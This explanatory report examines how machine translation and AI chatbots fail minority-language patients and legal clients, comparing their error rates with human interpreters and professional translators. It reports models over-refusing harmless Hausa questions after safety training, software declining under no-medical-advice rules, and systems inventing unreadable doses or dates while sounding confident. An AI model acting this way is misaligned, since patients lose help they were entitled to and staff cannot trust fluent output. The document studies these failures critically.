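# Hallucination and failure to abstain when AI serves patients and legal clients in minority languages

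## What can go wrong when an AI system serves someone in a minority language?

Hospitals, courts and public agencies usually work in one language, but many of the people they serve speak another. These institutions have long relied on interpreters for speech and translators for text. A qualified interpreter or translator has tested language skills, knows the vocabulary of the subject and has a duty to be accurate. An ad hoc interpreter is an untrained relative, friend or staff member who steps in when nobody qualified is available. Institutions now also use machine translation, which works without human involvement, and chatbots that answer questions in the person's own language. This software can add statements nobody made, omit part of what someone said, or answer when it should have called for a human.

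In the United States, the legal and census term for people who speak English less than "very well" is limited English proficiency (LEP). People rate their own English, and anyone who answers "well", "not well" or "not at all" counts as LEP, according to Migration Policy Institute's *Number and Share of Limited English Proficient (LEP) Persons, by State, 1990-2024*. Health researchers tend to quote a round figure. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* (Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025), for example, refers to over 25 million patients who prefer a language other than English. Newer survey data give a slightly higher number. According to USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home*, 74.2 million people aged five and over spoke another language at home in 2025, and 63.1% of them spoke English "very well". The remaining 27.4 million or so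 are roughly one person in twelve.

England and Wales have fewer such people, though the gap is smaller than the usual figures suggest. *Language, England and Wales* (Office for National Statistics, 2022) reports that in the 2021 census, 880,000 residents could not speak English well and 161,000 could not speak it at all. Another 1.8 million spoke it "well" but not "very well". The American measure would include them, bringing the total to about 2.8 million, or one person in twenty.

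### Minority languages and low-resource languages

For a hospital or a court, a minority language is any language other than the one it works in, however many people speak it. A low-resource language has little digital text or speech to train models on. People often confuse the two, but the difference matters for what software can do.

Spanish is a minority language in the United States, but plenty of data exists in it. About 44.9 million US residents speak it at home, and 63% of immigrants with LEP speak it, according to KFF's *Five Key Facts About Immigrants with Limited English Proficiency* (2024). Spanish is used on 6.0% of websites and English on 49.5%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026).

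Hausa is the reverse case: it is the majority language of northern Nigeria but has little text online. It is a minority language in a London hospital but not in a Kano clinic that works in Hausa. Fewer than 0.1% of websites use it, according to W3Techs' *Usage of Hausa as content language broken down by top level domains* (2026). *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of speakers at 80 to 100 million. Its tally of Hausa text by subject comes to about 7 million words, the length of perhaps seventy novels, though it leaves out some larger collections of forum posts and crawled web pages.

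"Low-resource" is a matter of degree, and researchers disagree about where it begins. Adjovi and colleagues call Hausa mid-resource because they compare it with Fongbe, a language of Benin with about 2 million speakers and about 170,000 words of text. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that used the term and found no common definition. Some papers defined it by the amount of data, others by the number of speakers, the supply of linguists or the existence of basic software tools. Quechua counted as low-resource despite having millions of speakers. A hospital therefore cannot judge a translation system's quality from the label and has to test the system in the language concerned.

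### Three different jobs

The first job is translating documents such as discharge instructions, consent forms and court notices. The original is fixed, and a translator has time to correct the draft before it reaches the patient or client.

Interpreting live speech allows no such pause. *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026), a brief for the California Health Care Foundation, describes the usual chain of programs. Speech recognition turns the speech into text, a translation model translates it, and a synthetic voice reads the translation aloud. Each program receives only the previous one's output. If speech recognition writes "fifty" when the speaker said "fifteen", the translation model can translate "fifty" correctly and the patient will still hear the wrong dose.

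Unlike a translation, a chatbot's direct answer in the person's language has no original text to be faithful to, so the test is whether the answer is true. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models matched medical questions in English and Hausa. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether treatment may stop. The correct answer is no, because the standard course lasts six months and stopping early is a main cause of drug resistance. A legal equivalent would be a tenant asking how many days remain to contest an eviction.

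### How the software produces a sentence

A neural machine translation system is a model that does nothing but translate. It was the leading technology until about 2023, by the account of Lopez and colleagues. Developers train it on pairs of sentences, each an original and its translation. One part of the network converts the source sentence into numbers, and another part writes the translation one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At every step the network gives each possible next word a probability, which depends on the source sentence and on the words already written, and the program picks a likely one. For a source x and a translation made up of the words y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole is

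p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

A large language model also writes one word at a time, but it learns mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, most of which isn't translation. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. When someone asks it to translate, the request, the source sentence and the translation so far form one long text, which the model continues. This makes it more flexible. Lopez and colleagues credit language models with better use of context over long passages, where the older systems struggle, and the same model can also simplify a leaflet or answer a question. But it can also fail in more ways. It may keep writing after the source has ended, answer in the wrong language, or not translate at all.

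In both designs, the choice of each word depends on the source and on how sentences in the output language normally run. A model that has seen little Dinka gets a weak signal from a Dinka sentence but still knows English very well, so it can write good English that has little to do with what the speaker said. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) describes one detection method, ALTI+, which searches for sentences in which the source contributed very little to the choice of words. When a model translates from English into a language with little data, the weakness is in the writing itself. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) is about language models that make up Irish words when they translate into Irish.

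### Hallucination, omission and mistranslation

A hallucination is output that is false or has no basis in the text the model received. An omission is source content missing from the translation or answer. A mistranslation gives the wrong meaning for something in the source. Haynes cites a well-known example from hospital discharge instructions, where "take with food" was translated as "eat it as food".

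Abstention means declining to answer or translate, or handing over to a human, when the system is likely to be wrong. A system can get this wrong by going ahead when it should have stopped, or by stopping when a usable answer was needed and possible. Silent failure is output that is blank, broken or in the wrong language. The table applies all of these terms to two short, invented texts.

| | Discharge sheet: "Take one tablet twice a day with food. Do not drink alcohol." | Court notice: "Send your answer by 14 March. If you do not, the judge may decide without you." |
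|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The translation adds "Stop when you feel better." | The translation adds "The court will give you a free lawyer." |
| Omission | The warning about alcohol is missing. | The second sentence is missing. |
| Mistranslation | "Take one tablet every second day." | "The court will send you its answer by 14 March." |
| Abstention failure, by answering | The scan is too blurred to show the dose, and the software supplies one. | The scan cuts off the date, and the software supplies one. |
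| Abstention failure, by refusing | The software declines, citing a rule against medical advice. | The software declines, citing a rule against legal advice. |
| Silent failure | The patient receives a blank page. | A Hausa speaker receives the notice in Swahili. |

Omissions can make a translated discharge sheet dangerous even when every remaining word is correct. Medical studies try to measure this danger by having reviewers judge whether an error is clinically impactful, meaning likely to delay care, impair care or harm the patient.

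Researchers define hallucination differently, so the same model can have a low hallucination rate in one paper and a high one in another without behaving any differently. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) uses the word only for translations with information completely unrelated to the input. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on translation from Sinhala into English, also includes output that stays on topic but fabricates specific facts, such as a changed number or a substituted name. Most people would call a changed number a mistranslation. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) uses a still wider definition that includes refusals and replies in the wrong language.

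Several kinds of hallucination can occur together. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined language models' translations into English from a number of low-resource languages. Hallucinations were pervasive in translations from Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. Medical conversation was affected most, and in many cases the models had invented the output for the entire set. Some of the output was random, and some was on topic but unrelated to the source sentence. Some contained a real translation with added material, which is probably the hardest kind to catch because a spot check of the first few words would miss the additions.

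### Why the reader does not notice

Someone who reads both languages can check a translation by comparing the two texts. Clinics often have no such person, which is why they use the software. The doctor reads the English and the patient reads the Vietnamese, and each text looks fine to its reader even when the two don't match.

A person who has only half understood a letter tends to translate it haltingly, so smooth prose from a human translator is at least weak evidence of understanding. But software's fluency depends on how much text in the output language it was trained on, and is little evidence that it has interpreted the source correctly. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* reports that the additions language models make can be "perfectly fluent", even where most of the sentence is a proper translation.

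Small shifts in meaning are just as easy to miss. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, imagines a patient who uses an idiom to describe tightness in the chest. The software translates this as "discomfort" when the patient meant "pressure". The doctor sees nothing wrong on the screen, takes the complaint to be mild, and delays further tests. A trained interpreter would have asked the patient what the phrase meant.

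Staff who read only one language can still use another program to check a machine translation. It can translate the text back into English (back-translation) or predict the translation's quality without a human version to compare it with (quality estimation).

### Answering, refusing and failing silently

If the reader cannot see an error, the system would have to flag it. In a viewpoint article, Lopez Vera argues that today's systems are not built to do this, and that while an interpreter can ask for clarification or admit doubt, the software delivers good and bad output with the same apparent confidence. This is an argument rather than a measured result, but researchers can test how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which they call calibration.

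Training a model to be more cautious can make it refuse harmless questions, which leaves a patient with an ordinary question about a medicine without help. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with downloadable weights, 200 harmless questions in Hausa. It refused 9.6% of them. After further training on 3,000 human-corrected Hausa examples of safe behaviour, it refused 40.5%. With 7,000 machine-translated examples added, it refused 24.5%, and a second training stage, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, reduced this to 11%. Another language model did the scoring, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the differences are large.

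The same team found that a model can refuse harmful requests because it is weak in the language rather than because it is cautious. Before any extra training, the model refused all 500 harmful requests, a perfect safety score. But the scoring model rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and when the researchers read examples, they found that the model had often failed to engage with the Hausa at all.

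Much of that is silent failure, and Gabriel and colleagues saw several forms of it among the five small models in their Hausa study. One, a medical model, returned nothing to most of the questions. Another answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili, an unrelated language from the other side of Africa. A third produced text that the raters could not assign to any language they expected. The study's sixth model, a leading commercial one, wrote fluent Hausa throughout. These failures are called silent because the institution may not notice them, although a Hausa speaker does at once. A nurse in London who reads neither language cannot tell a page of Swahili from a page of Hausa, and may hand it over and record that the patient received instructions.

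The study's two raters, both fluent in Hausa, agreed well on which answers were correct but poorly on which were harmful. Almost all of their 22 disagreements concerned garbled or evasive replies to emergencies. One rater held that text nobody can understand cannot hurt anyone, while the other held that a parent whose child can no longer drink is harmed by getting gibberish instead of "go to hospital now". Gabriel and colleagues adopted the second view for emergencies and the first for everything else.

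## How much harm do language barriers cause, and how much do interpreters prevent?

Language barriers harmed patients long before hospitals had translation software, and human interpreters make mistakes too. How good a machine needs to be depends on how often patients are harmed when nobody interprets, and on how many errors a professional interpreter or a relative makes in the same conversation.

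### The Ramirez case

The most famous case dates from January 1980. Price-Wise reconstructed it in *An Intoxicating Error* from interviews with the patient, his family, doctors and lawyers. Willie Ramirez, who was 18, ate a fast-food hamburger and fell unconscious that evening. His Cuban family blamed the hamburger and told the emergency doctor that he was "intoxicado", which in Cuban Spanish means ill from something one has eaten. The doctor understood "intoxicated". When Ramirez's girlfriend mentioned that the couple had been arguing, the doctor concluded that he had deliberately overdosed. Ramirez had a brain haemorrhage. Staff treated him for an overdose while the bleeding continued, and he became quadriplegic.

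Other accounts differ in the details. Flores (2006), in *Language Barriers to Health Care in the United States*, writes that Ramirez used the word himself before collapsing, and that paramedics misunderstood it when his girlfriend and her mother repeated it. Flores puts the delay at more than 36 hours, while Van Kempen (2007), in *Legal Risks of Ineffective Communication*, puts it at nearly three days. Both report a malpractice settlement of about $71 million.

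The doctor assumed a Spanish word meant the same as the English word it resembles. Nobody called an interpreter, because both sides thought they understood each other, yet Price-Wise calls the mistake an interpreting error.

Language was only part of what went wrong. In a 2008 article quoted in Zhang's *Intoxicado* (2017), Price-Wise writes that the physical examination had itself pointed to an overdose. The doctor who admitted Ramirez to intensive care spoke Spanish but did not go over the history again, which Price-Wise attributes to disdain for a working-class family. The family was also wrong about the hamburger, so even a perfect interpreter would have passed on a mistaken theory about food. That might still have saved him, since it would have weakened the case for an overdose and perhaps brought in a neurosurgeon sooner. According to the lawsuit, he could then have walked out of the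 hospital.

An interpreter who speaks the wrong language may not help at all. Van Kempen describes Rita Quintero, a Tarahumara woman from Mexico whom doctors in Kansas judged mentally ill and kept in hospital for 12 years. Staff occasionally brought in Spanish interpreters, but Quintero knew little Spanish. The hospital released her after an advocacy group intervened and someone found an interpreter who spoke her language. A court later allowed her lawsuit to proceed, holding that doctors cannot obtain informed consent in a language the patient does not understand.

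### Reported adverse events

Cases like these cannot show how common the harm is. The figures researchers often cite come from a pilot study, *Language proficiency and adverse events in US hospitals* (Divi, Koss and colleagues, 2007), which collected 1,083 incident reports from six hospitals over seven months in 2005. Of these, 832 concerned English speakers and 251 patients with limited English proficiency (LEP). A nurse classified each event by type, cause and harm.

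Among events reported in enough detail to judge, 49.1% of those affecting LEP patients involved physical harm, compared with 29.5% of those affecting English speakers. When there was physical harm, it was moderate or worse in 46.8% of the events affecting LEP patients and 24.4% of those affecting English speakers. Communication failures contributed to 52.4% of the events affecting LEP patients and 35.9% of those affecting English speakers.

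The percentages are shares of reported adverse events, and most patients never appear in an incident report, so the figures do not mean that half of LEP patients come to harm in hospital. The number of reports does not show how common adverse events are either, because the researchers asked for random samples of 20 from each language group, or for every report where a hospital had fewer. They could not calculate a rate per patient because the hospitals found it too burdensome to sort admissions by language. A guide from the US government's healthcare quality agency, AHRQ, words the finding correctly: LEP patients are more likely to suffer physical harm "when errors occur".

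Differences in reporting alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose English speakers and LEP patients each have 100 incidents, 30 of which cause harm. Staff report every incident involving an English speaker, so 30% of those reports describe harm. For LEP patients, they report all 30 harmful incidents but only 31 of the 70 harmless ones, perhaps because a patient who cannot talk to the nurse never mentions a pill that looked wrong. Then 30 of the 61 reports, or 49%, describe harm, even though the same share of incidents caused harm in both groups.

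The data show some sign of this. About two-thirds of the gap comes from events with "no detectable harm", meaning that harm may have occurred but nobody could establish it. These made up 24.4% of English speakers' events but only 10.8% of LEP patients'. Missing reports of harmless incidents would not explain why LEP patients' harmful events were also more severe, though staff may have under-reported minor injuries as well.

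One hospital also supplied 157 of the 251 LEP reports and another supplied only one, so the LEP figures largely describe one institution. The reports rarely recorded whether an interpreter was present. Divi and colleagues give good reason to suspect that language barriers make hospital care more dangerous, but they don't estimate how much more dangerous, or how many of these injuries an interpreter would have prevented.

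### Readmissions and return visits

Studies that count patients find smaller differences. *Association between language discordance and unplanned hospital readmissions or emergency department revisits* (Chu, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 49 studies, 36 of them American. It compared patients who shared the health system's main language with patients who preferred another, using odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

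The odds of returning to hospital within about a month were 1.11 times as high for adults who preferred another language as for majority-language patients (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.18). If 15 in every 100 majority-language patients returned, between 16 and 17 in every 100 of the others would. The odds of an adult returning to the emergency department within 30 days were 1.07 times as high. For children whose parents did not share the staff's language, the odds of returning to the emergency department were 1.12 times as high within 72 hours but only 1.02 times as high within a week. Results varied a good deal between studies, and only 11 of the 31 studies of adult readmission found a statistically significant link.

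The evidence on other outcomes is mixed. AHRQ cites research in which children from Spanish-speaking LEP families had a much greater risk of serious medical events in hospital. But *Preferred language and diagnostic errors in the pediatric emergency department* (Lowe, Leonard and Dominguez, 2023) found similar proportions of diagnostic errors whichever language the family spoke. *Disparities in Rates of Inpatient Mortality and Adverse Events* summarises earlier research in which language did not seem to affect deaths in hospital.

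In the review, where researchers had confirmed that patients had access to an interpreter or used one, the odds ratio for adult readmission was 0.90 (0.77 to 1.05), so there was no sign of extra readmissions. Where interpreter use was unknown, the odds ratio was 1.14 (1.06 to 1.22). A rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that chance alone would rarely produce so wide a gap.

Interpreters could reduce readmissions by helping patients understand how to take their medicines. California Healthline's *Non-English Speaking Hospital Patients at Greater Risk of Medical Errors, Study Finds* describes a survey of uninsured patients in 2000, including 331 who needed an interpreter but did not get one. Of these 331, 27% said they left hospital without understanding how to take their medicines. A patient who takes the wrong dose at home may well be readmitted within a month.

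But the group with confirmed interpreters is very small. The review's abstract mentions four studies, while its main text refers to four sets of results from two studies. Hospitals that make sure patients have interpreters may also be better at arranging follow-up appointments or explaining medicines, and either could reduce readmissions.

The comparison between language groups has a similar weakness. People who speak a minority language differ from other patients in income, migration status and ethnicity, and Chu and colleagues point out that each of these independently affects health and care. Minority-language speakers may also use different hospitals. *The Impact of Language Barriers on Hospital Choice* (Nellis, 2024) reports on research in which LEP patients appeared to travel further to reach lower-quality hospitals, possibly because those hospitals had multilingual staff. A high readmission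 rate at such a hospital could be due more to the hospital than to the language barrier.

The studies in the review defined language barriers in different ways. Most used the patient's stated language, while others used a bill for interpreting or a note in the medical record. Chu and colleagues observe that some patients claim to prefer the majority language because they fear discrimination. That puts people with a language barrier in the comparison group, which would tend to hide part of the effect.

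A newer review, *The Impact of Limited English Proficiency on Healthcare Access and Outcomes* (2024), relies on much the same kind of evidence. Of its 31 hospital studies, 18 analyzed existing records, and eight used data from California's public hospitals or health systems.

### How many errors interpreters make

Researchers can measure an interpreter's accuracy more directly by recording a visit and comparing what each person said with what the interpreter passed on. Flores and colleagues (2012) did this in the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts, recording 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families over 30 months. Professionals interpreted 20 of the visits, ad hoc interpreters handled 27, and 10 had no interpreter.

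In a summary for Physician's Weekly, Flores reports 1,884 errors, or about 33 a visit. About 18% could have had clinical consequences, such as saying tablespoons instead of teaspoons, which triples the dose. The share of errors with possible clinical consequences was 12% for professional interpreters, 22% for ad hoc interpreters and 20% where there was no interpreter. These percentages don't measure how much each family managed to communicate, so on their own they don't show that an untrained relative is no better than no interpreter.

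Training made a large difference. Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of it made a median of 12 errors per visit, and 2% of their errors were potentially consequential. Those with less training made a median of 33, and 12% were potentially consequential. Very roughly, that is one potentially consequential error every four visits for the better-trained group and four per visit for the other. Years of experience made no such difference. The two groups shared only 20 visits, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the gap does show that the human baseline depends heavily on the interpreter.

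An earlier study by the same team, in 2003, used recordings of children's visits over seven months. AHRQ's guide reports that most of the interpreting errors had potential clinical consequences, and that errors by ad hoc interpreters were significantly more likely to have them than errors by hospital interpreters. The later study's figure was 18%, which suggests that such percentages should not be compared across studies, even when the same researchers produced them.

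Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015), in *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters*, recorded 32 visits by Spanish-speaking adults at a public clinic in northern California in 2005. The professional interpreters, who had taken a 40-hour course and passed an exam, worked either in the room or by video. The ad hoc interpreters were four adult children of patients and an untrained nurse. Researchers divided the transcripts into 2,944 stretches of speech and marked each as accurate or not, without knowing which kind of interpreter had spoken. Two doctors then judged how much each error mattered.

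The table's first and last columns of figures come from the article, and the middle two are calculated from its totals. "Serious" means the doctors rated the error moderately or highly clinically significant.

| Interpreter | Stretches of speech with an error | Errors per visit | Serious errors per visit | Share of errors that were serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional in the room (5 visits) | 25% | about 26 | about 1 | 3% |
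| Professional by video (22 visits) | 23% | about 19 | about 1 | 7% |
| Ad hoc (5 visits) | 54% | about 64 | about 5 | 8% |

The differences in the last column were not statistically significant. Nápoles and colleagues describe the adjusted odds of a serious error as significantly lower for in-person professionals, but their reported interval runs from −1.05 to 0.92, apparently on a logarithmic scale. It includes zero, so it shows no clear difference. An ad hoc interpreter's typical error was probably about as dangerous as a professional's, but ad hoc interpreters made far more errors, so their patients faced more serious ones in total. Only five visits used ad hoc interpreters, though, so one very talkative family could change the averages.

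Omissions made up 65% of all errors. In one visit the doctor said the patient had no infection and everything else looked good, and the interpreter left out both statements. Substitutions and additions were less common but more often serious. One patient told the doctor in Spanish that his chest did not hurt, and the interpreter reported chest pain. Another interpreter changed the instructions for extra-strength Tylenol from two tablets every six hours to two every four hours, which could add up to 6 grams of the drug a day.

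The relatives and the nurse answered a question themselves instead of passing it on in 16% of the stretches of speech, while professional interpreters did so in 1%. If a daughter replies that her mother has had chest pain for a week, she may be right, but the doctor has not heard the mother describe the pain and the mother does not know what the doctor asked.

The clinicians in the room rated the three kinds of interpreting about equally, although the ad hoc interpreters made errors in more than half of what they interpreted. Patients rated video interpreting highest and professionals in the room no better than relatives. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of accuracy for human interpreters as well as for software.

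About a quarter of what the professional interpreters handled in this clinic contained an error, although most of the errors were harmless, so a machine could match them without being flawless. A fair comparison would score the machine and the interpreter on the same conversations, using the same definition of a serious error. It would also have to specify who is interpreting, because doing better than a patient's son is much easier than doing better than an interpreter with 100 hours of training. Written translation needs a separate comparison.

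All of these recordings are of Spanish-speaking patients in American clinics and emergency departments. The figures are a weak guide to how well human interpreters perform in courtrooms, which have their own vocabulary, or in languages such as Dinka and Kanuri, whose interpreters are harder to find, train and test in the US than Spanish ones.

### What experiments could settle

The recordings show that professional interpreters make fewer errors, but the ratings only describe what those errors might have led to. Neither the 2012 study nor Nápoles and colleagues measured whether any patient came to harm. To find out how much harm interpreters prevent, researchers would have to compare what later happens to similar patients with and without one.

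Four of the studies that Chu and colleagues reviewed included only patients who did not share the staff's language, and compared readmission between those who were provided with an interpreter and those who were not. This removes the differences between English speakers and everyone else. But staff may be more likely to call an interpreter for a very sick patient or a complicated decision, and those patients are more likely to return anyway. Interpreters could therefore look useless, or even harmful, when they had helped.

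Experiments avoid this problem if they assign interpreters at random. Chu and colleagues list five experimental studies, which vary widely in quality, and none was randomised. A 2017 study of medical inpatients in San Francisco scored 8 out of 9 on the reviewers' quality scale, while two others scored 3. One of those two tested a new template for Spanish discharge instructions and the other studied children receiving care at home by remote link, so neither tested interpreters. An earlier review that Chu and colleagues cite, which covered hospital programmes to improve language access, found no studies that measured readmissions or return visits.

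Randomised trials do exist on the narrower question of which form of interpreting works better. In one from 2015, which Chu and colleagues also cite, researchers compared telephone with video interpreting for parents in a children's emergency department. Such a comparison can't show how much harm either form prevents.

Trials that compare professional interpreters with untrained (ad hoc) ones are hard to run, mainly for ethical reasons. Nápoles and colleagues could not assign patients to interpreters at random because clinic staff thought it wrong to give someone an ad hoc interpreter when video had made professionals more widely available. The staff worried about confidentiality as well as quality of care. Nápoles and colleagues suggest that future trials compare only different kinds of professional interpreting. However, a hospital that cannot give everyone a professional at once could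 introduce the service ward by ward, in random order, and compare the wards that have it with those still waiting.

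## How often do machine-translated medical documents contain dangerous errors?

Written translation is easier to test than live interpreting because a reviewer can compare the original and the translation for as long as necessary. Most researchers have tested discharge instructions, which tell a patient or parent what to do after leaving hospital. Their results differ so much by language that an overall error rate would mean little. Software now comes close to professional translators in Spanish, but a commercial system from Microsoft made a serious error in almost every Somali document.

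### Early tests of Google Translate

*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2014 study that found Google Translate only 57% accurate for medical phrases. Google later improved its method, and by 2019 the results were much better. In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) had professional translators check Google's translations of emergency department instructions. Taira and colleagues report that the translators found 8% of the Spanish and 19% of the Chinese inaccurate, and judged 2% of the Spanish and 8% of the Chinese potentially harmful.

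Taira and colleagues then tested seven languages by running 20 common discharge phrases through Google Translate and asking 20 bilingual volunteers, none of whom worked in health care, to explain each translation in English. The translations kept the original meaning in 94% of the Spanish judgements, 90% of the Tagalog, about 80% of the Korean, Chinese and Vietnamese, 67.5% of the Farsi and 55% of the Armenian. Only two volunteers spoke Armenian, so the true figure for that language could be from 38% to 71%.

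One Armenian translation told patients to take an anti-tank missile for pain, where the English said ibuprofen. A Chinese translation changed a warning that the patient's level of Coumadin, a blood thinner, was too high into a warning about the patient's soybean level. The first Farsi worksheet was unreadable because the text ran from left to right.

### The Seattle study

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative comparison with professional translators. It covers 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital issued between May 2023 and May 2024. The texts ranged from 76 to 1,177 words, with a median of 243, and 27 came from templates. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated all 34 into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali,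 the hospital's four most common languages after English.

Azure AI Translator is a neural machine translation system, so the results do not measure what ChatGPT or other language models can do. The hospital had tried both kinds of software on two instructions per language. Its language staff preferred neural machine translation, and its informatics leaders strongly preferred it because they feared a language model would hallucinate in material for patients.

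The team also tried to adapt the software by giving it the hospital's own professionally translated leaflets: 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Bilingual staff found that this improved only the Vietnamese translations. The vendor had not enabled the option for Somali, where the translations most needed improvement.

Martos and colleagues split the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. For each language, two other professional translators divided the scoring, without knowing which version came from a machine (though clumsy wording may sometimes have revealed it). The same translator scored both versions of a section, rating each from 1 to 5 for fluency, adequacy (how complete and accurate it was), meaning and severity of errors. The researchers counted an error as clinically impactful if its severity score was 1 (harms the patient), 2 (impairs care)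 or 3 (delays care). When a translator was unsure of the clinical effect, two pediatricians decided.

The category is broad. One translation that scored 1 told parents to check that the "test tube", rather than the nasogastric tube, was in the right place before each feeding. Another, which scored 2, listed "changes in poetry" instead of changes in sensation among the things to expect after surgery. A third, which scored 3, had an unintelligible word in place of "limping" in a list of reasons to call the cardiologist. Translating "lethargy" as "excessive sleeping" scored 4 and did not count.

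The researchers compared the average scores with a noninferiority test, which checks for evidence that the software is no more than a fixed margin worse than the professionals. The team and its language staff set that margin at 0.2 points. The software passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies below 0.2.

Spanish passed on severity, where the gap was 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.14), and on adequacy. It narrowly failed on meaning, where the interval ended at exactly 0.20, and clearly failed on fluency. Martos and colleagues call the Spanish inferior in meaning, which is too strong because the interval also includes zero. In the other three languages, the software was worse on every score by more than the margin. Somali had the largest gaps, 1.7 to 2.1 points on a scale that spans four points.

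The counts of clinically impactful errors are more useful than the average scores, because an average can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose the software matches the professional in 19 sections out of 20 and scores 1 instead of 5 in the twentieth. The average gap is only 0.2 points, even though the error in the twentieth section could harm a child.

### From one section to a whole document

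A family receives a whole document, and one dangerous section is enough to make it unsafe. If each section has the same chance p of containing a clinically impactful error, and errors occur independently, the chance that a document with n sections contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The 34 Seattle documents had 148 sections, an average of about 4.35 each. In Spanish, 10 of the 148 machine-translated sections (6.8%) had such an error. At that rate, the formula predicts that 1 − 0.932^4.35, or about 26%, of documents would have at least one. The graders found at least one in 8 of the 34 documents (23.5%).

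The table repeats the calculation for each language. The section figures and observed document figures come from Martos and colleagues, and the predictions come from the formula.

| | Sections with an error | Documents, predicted | Documents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, machine | 7% | 26% | 23.5% |
| Spanish, professional | 7% | 26% | 11.8% |
| Vietnamese, machine | 41% | 90% | 82.4% |
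| Vietnamese, professional | 14% | 47% | 38.2% |
| Chinese, machine | 52% | 96% | 88.2% |
| Chinese, professional | 20% | 61% | 58.8% |
| Somali, machine | 92% | over 99% | 97.1% |
| Somali, professional | 13% | 45% | 32.4% |

The observed figure is always lower than the prediction. For machine-translated Chinese, the formula predicts between one and two clean documents out of 34, and there were four. One possible reason is that errors cluster, because a document full of rare terms has several errors while a simple one has none. Another is that the documents differed in length. A document with a single section has a 48% chance of being clean in Chinese, so if only five of the 34 were that short, two or three of those five would be expected to be clean. Differences in length could therefore explain the whole gap.

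In the Spanish translations, professionals and software each had ten bad sections, but the professionals' were clustered in four documents and the software's were spread across eight. Martos and colleagues report that this difference was not significant (P = .22). With only 34 documents, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so it is less certain that software is as good as a professional for a whole Spanish document than for a single section.

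Longer documents are more likely to contain a clinically impactful error. At the Spanish rate, a document of ten sections would have about an even chance of containing one. To keep such errors to 5% of average-length documents, they would have to occur in no more than about 1.2% of sections. Neither the software nor the professionals came close to that rate in any language.

More than half of the professionals' Chinese documents contained an impactful error, which is worse than one might expect. The professionals may have translated badly, or the Chinese graders may have been strict. Different people graded each language, so the study can't reliably show whether the software is worse in Chinese than in Vietnamese. Comparing machine and professional translations within the same language is much more reliable. As in the interpreter studies, nobody checked whether any patient was harmed.

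### Does a language model do better?

In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o translate 20 instructions that doctors at a children's hospital had written for particular patients. The instructions averaged 75 words each. The researchers gave the model a short, simple prompt in December 2024 and kept its first answer. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the results alongside professional translations, without knowing which was which.

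In Armenian, ChatGPT-4o scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, while the professional translators scored 3.6. It also did badly in Somali, and it generally scored lower than the translators in Arabic and Chinese, but by a smaller margin. It was about level with them in Spanish and also in Bengali (3.6 against 3.5), even though Bengali is usually considered underrepresented online.

Spanish translations were strong and Somali translations were weak in both the Seattle study and this one, so replacing a neural system with a 2024 language model did not close the gap between languages, though it may have narrowed it. Brewster and colleagues report average ratings rather than a count of dangerous errors, so their results cannot be compared directly with the 92% for Somali. Their raters also agreed only moderately in every language except Armenian.

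The third option tested was a ChatGPT draft corrected by a professional. Raters chose the corrected drafts most often, 46.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for translations professionals wrote from scratch. Correcting a draft took 7.1 minutes on average, while a new translation took 16.8.

The two weakest languages differed in ways the averages don't show. Armenian linguists spent 11.2 minutes correcting each draft, almost as long as a fresh translation, and their versions scored higher than those of professionals working alone (3.9 against 3.6). Somali linguists spent only 3.9 minutes, against 21 for a fresh translation, and their versions scored below the professionals' for adequacy and fluency. They may have left errors in place, although ratings for meaning and risk of harm were similar to the professionals'. Human correction saves the most time when the draft is good, so a very quick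 correction of a bad draft is cause for concern.

### Counts of harmful errors

Some studies of language models count potentially harmful errors, and their figures are far lower than Seattle's. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues) compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency department instructions written for individual patients. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Russian, ChatGPT-4 was accurate for about 89% of sentences and Google Translate for about 80%. No more than 6% of instructions contained a potentially harmful error.

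Kokorelias and colleagues attribute the lower Russian scores to long, awkward sentences in the doctors' English rather than to a shortage of Russian text. But if the same English was translated into all three languages, those sentences alone cannot explain why Russian scored lower.

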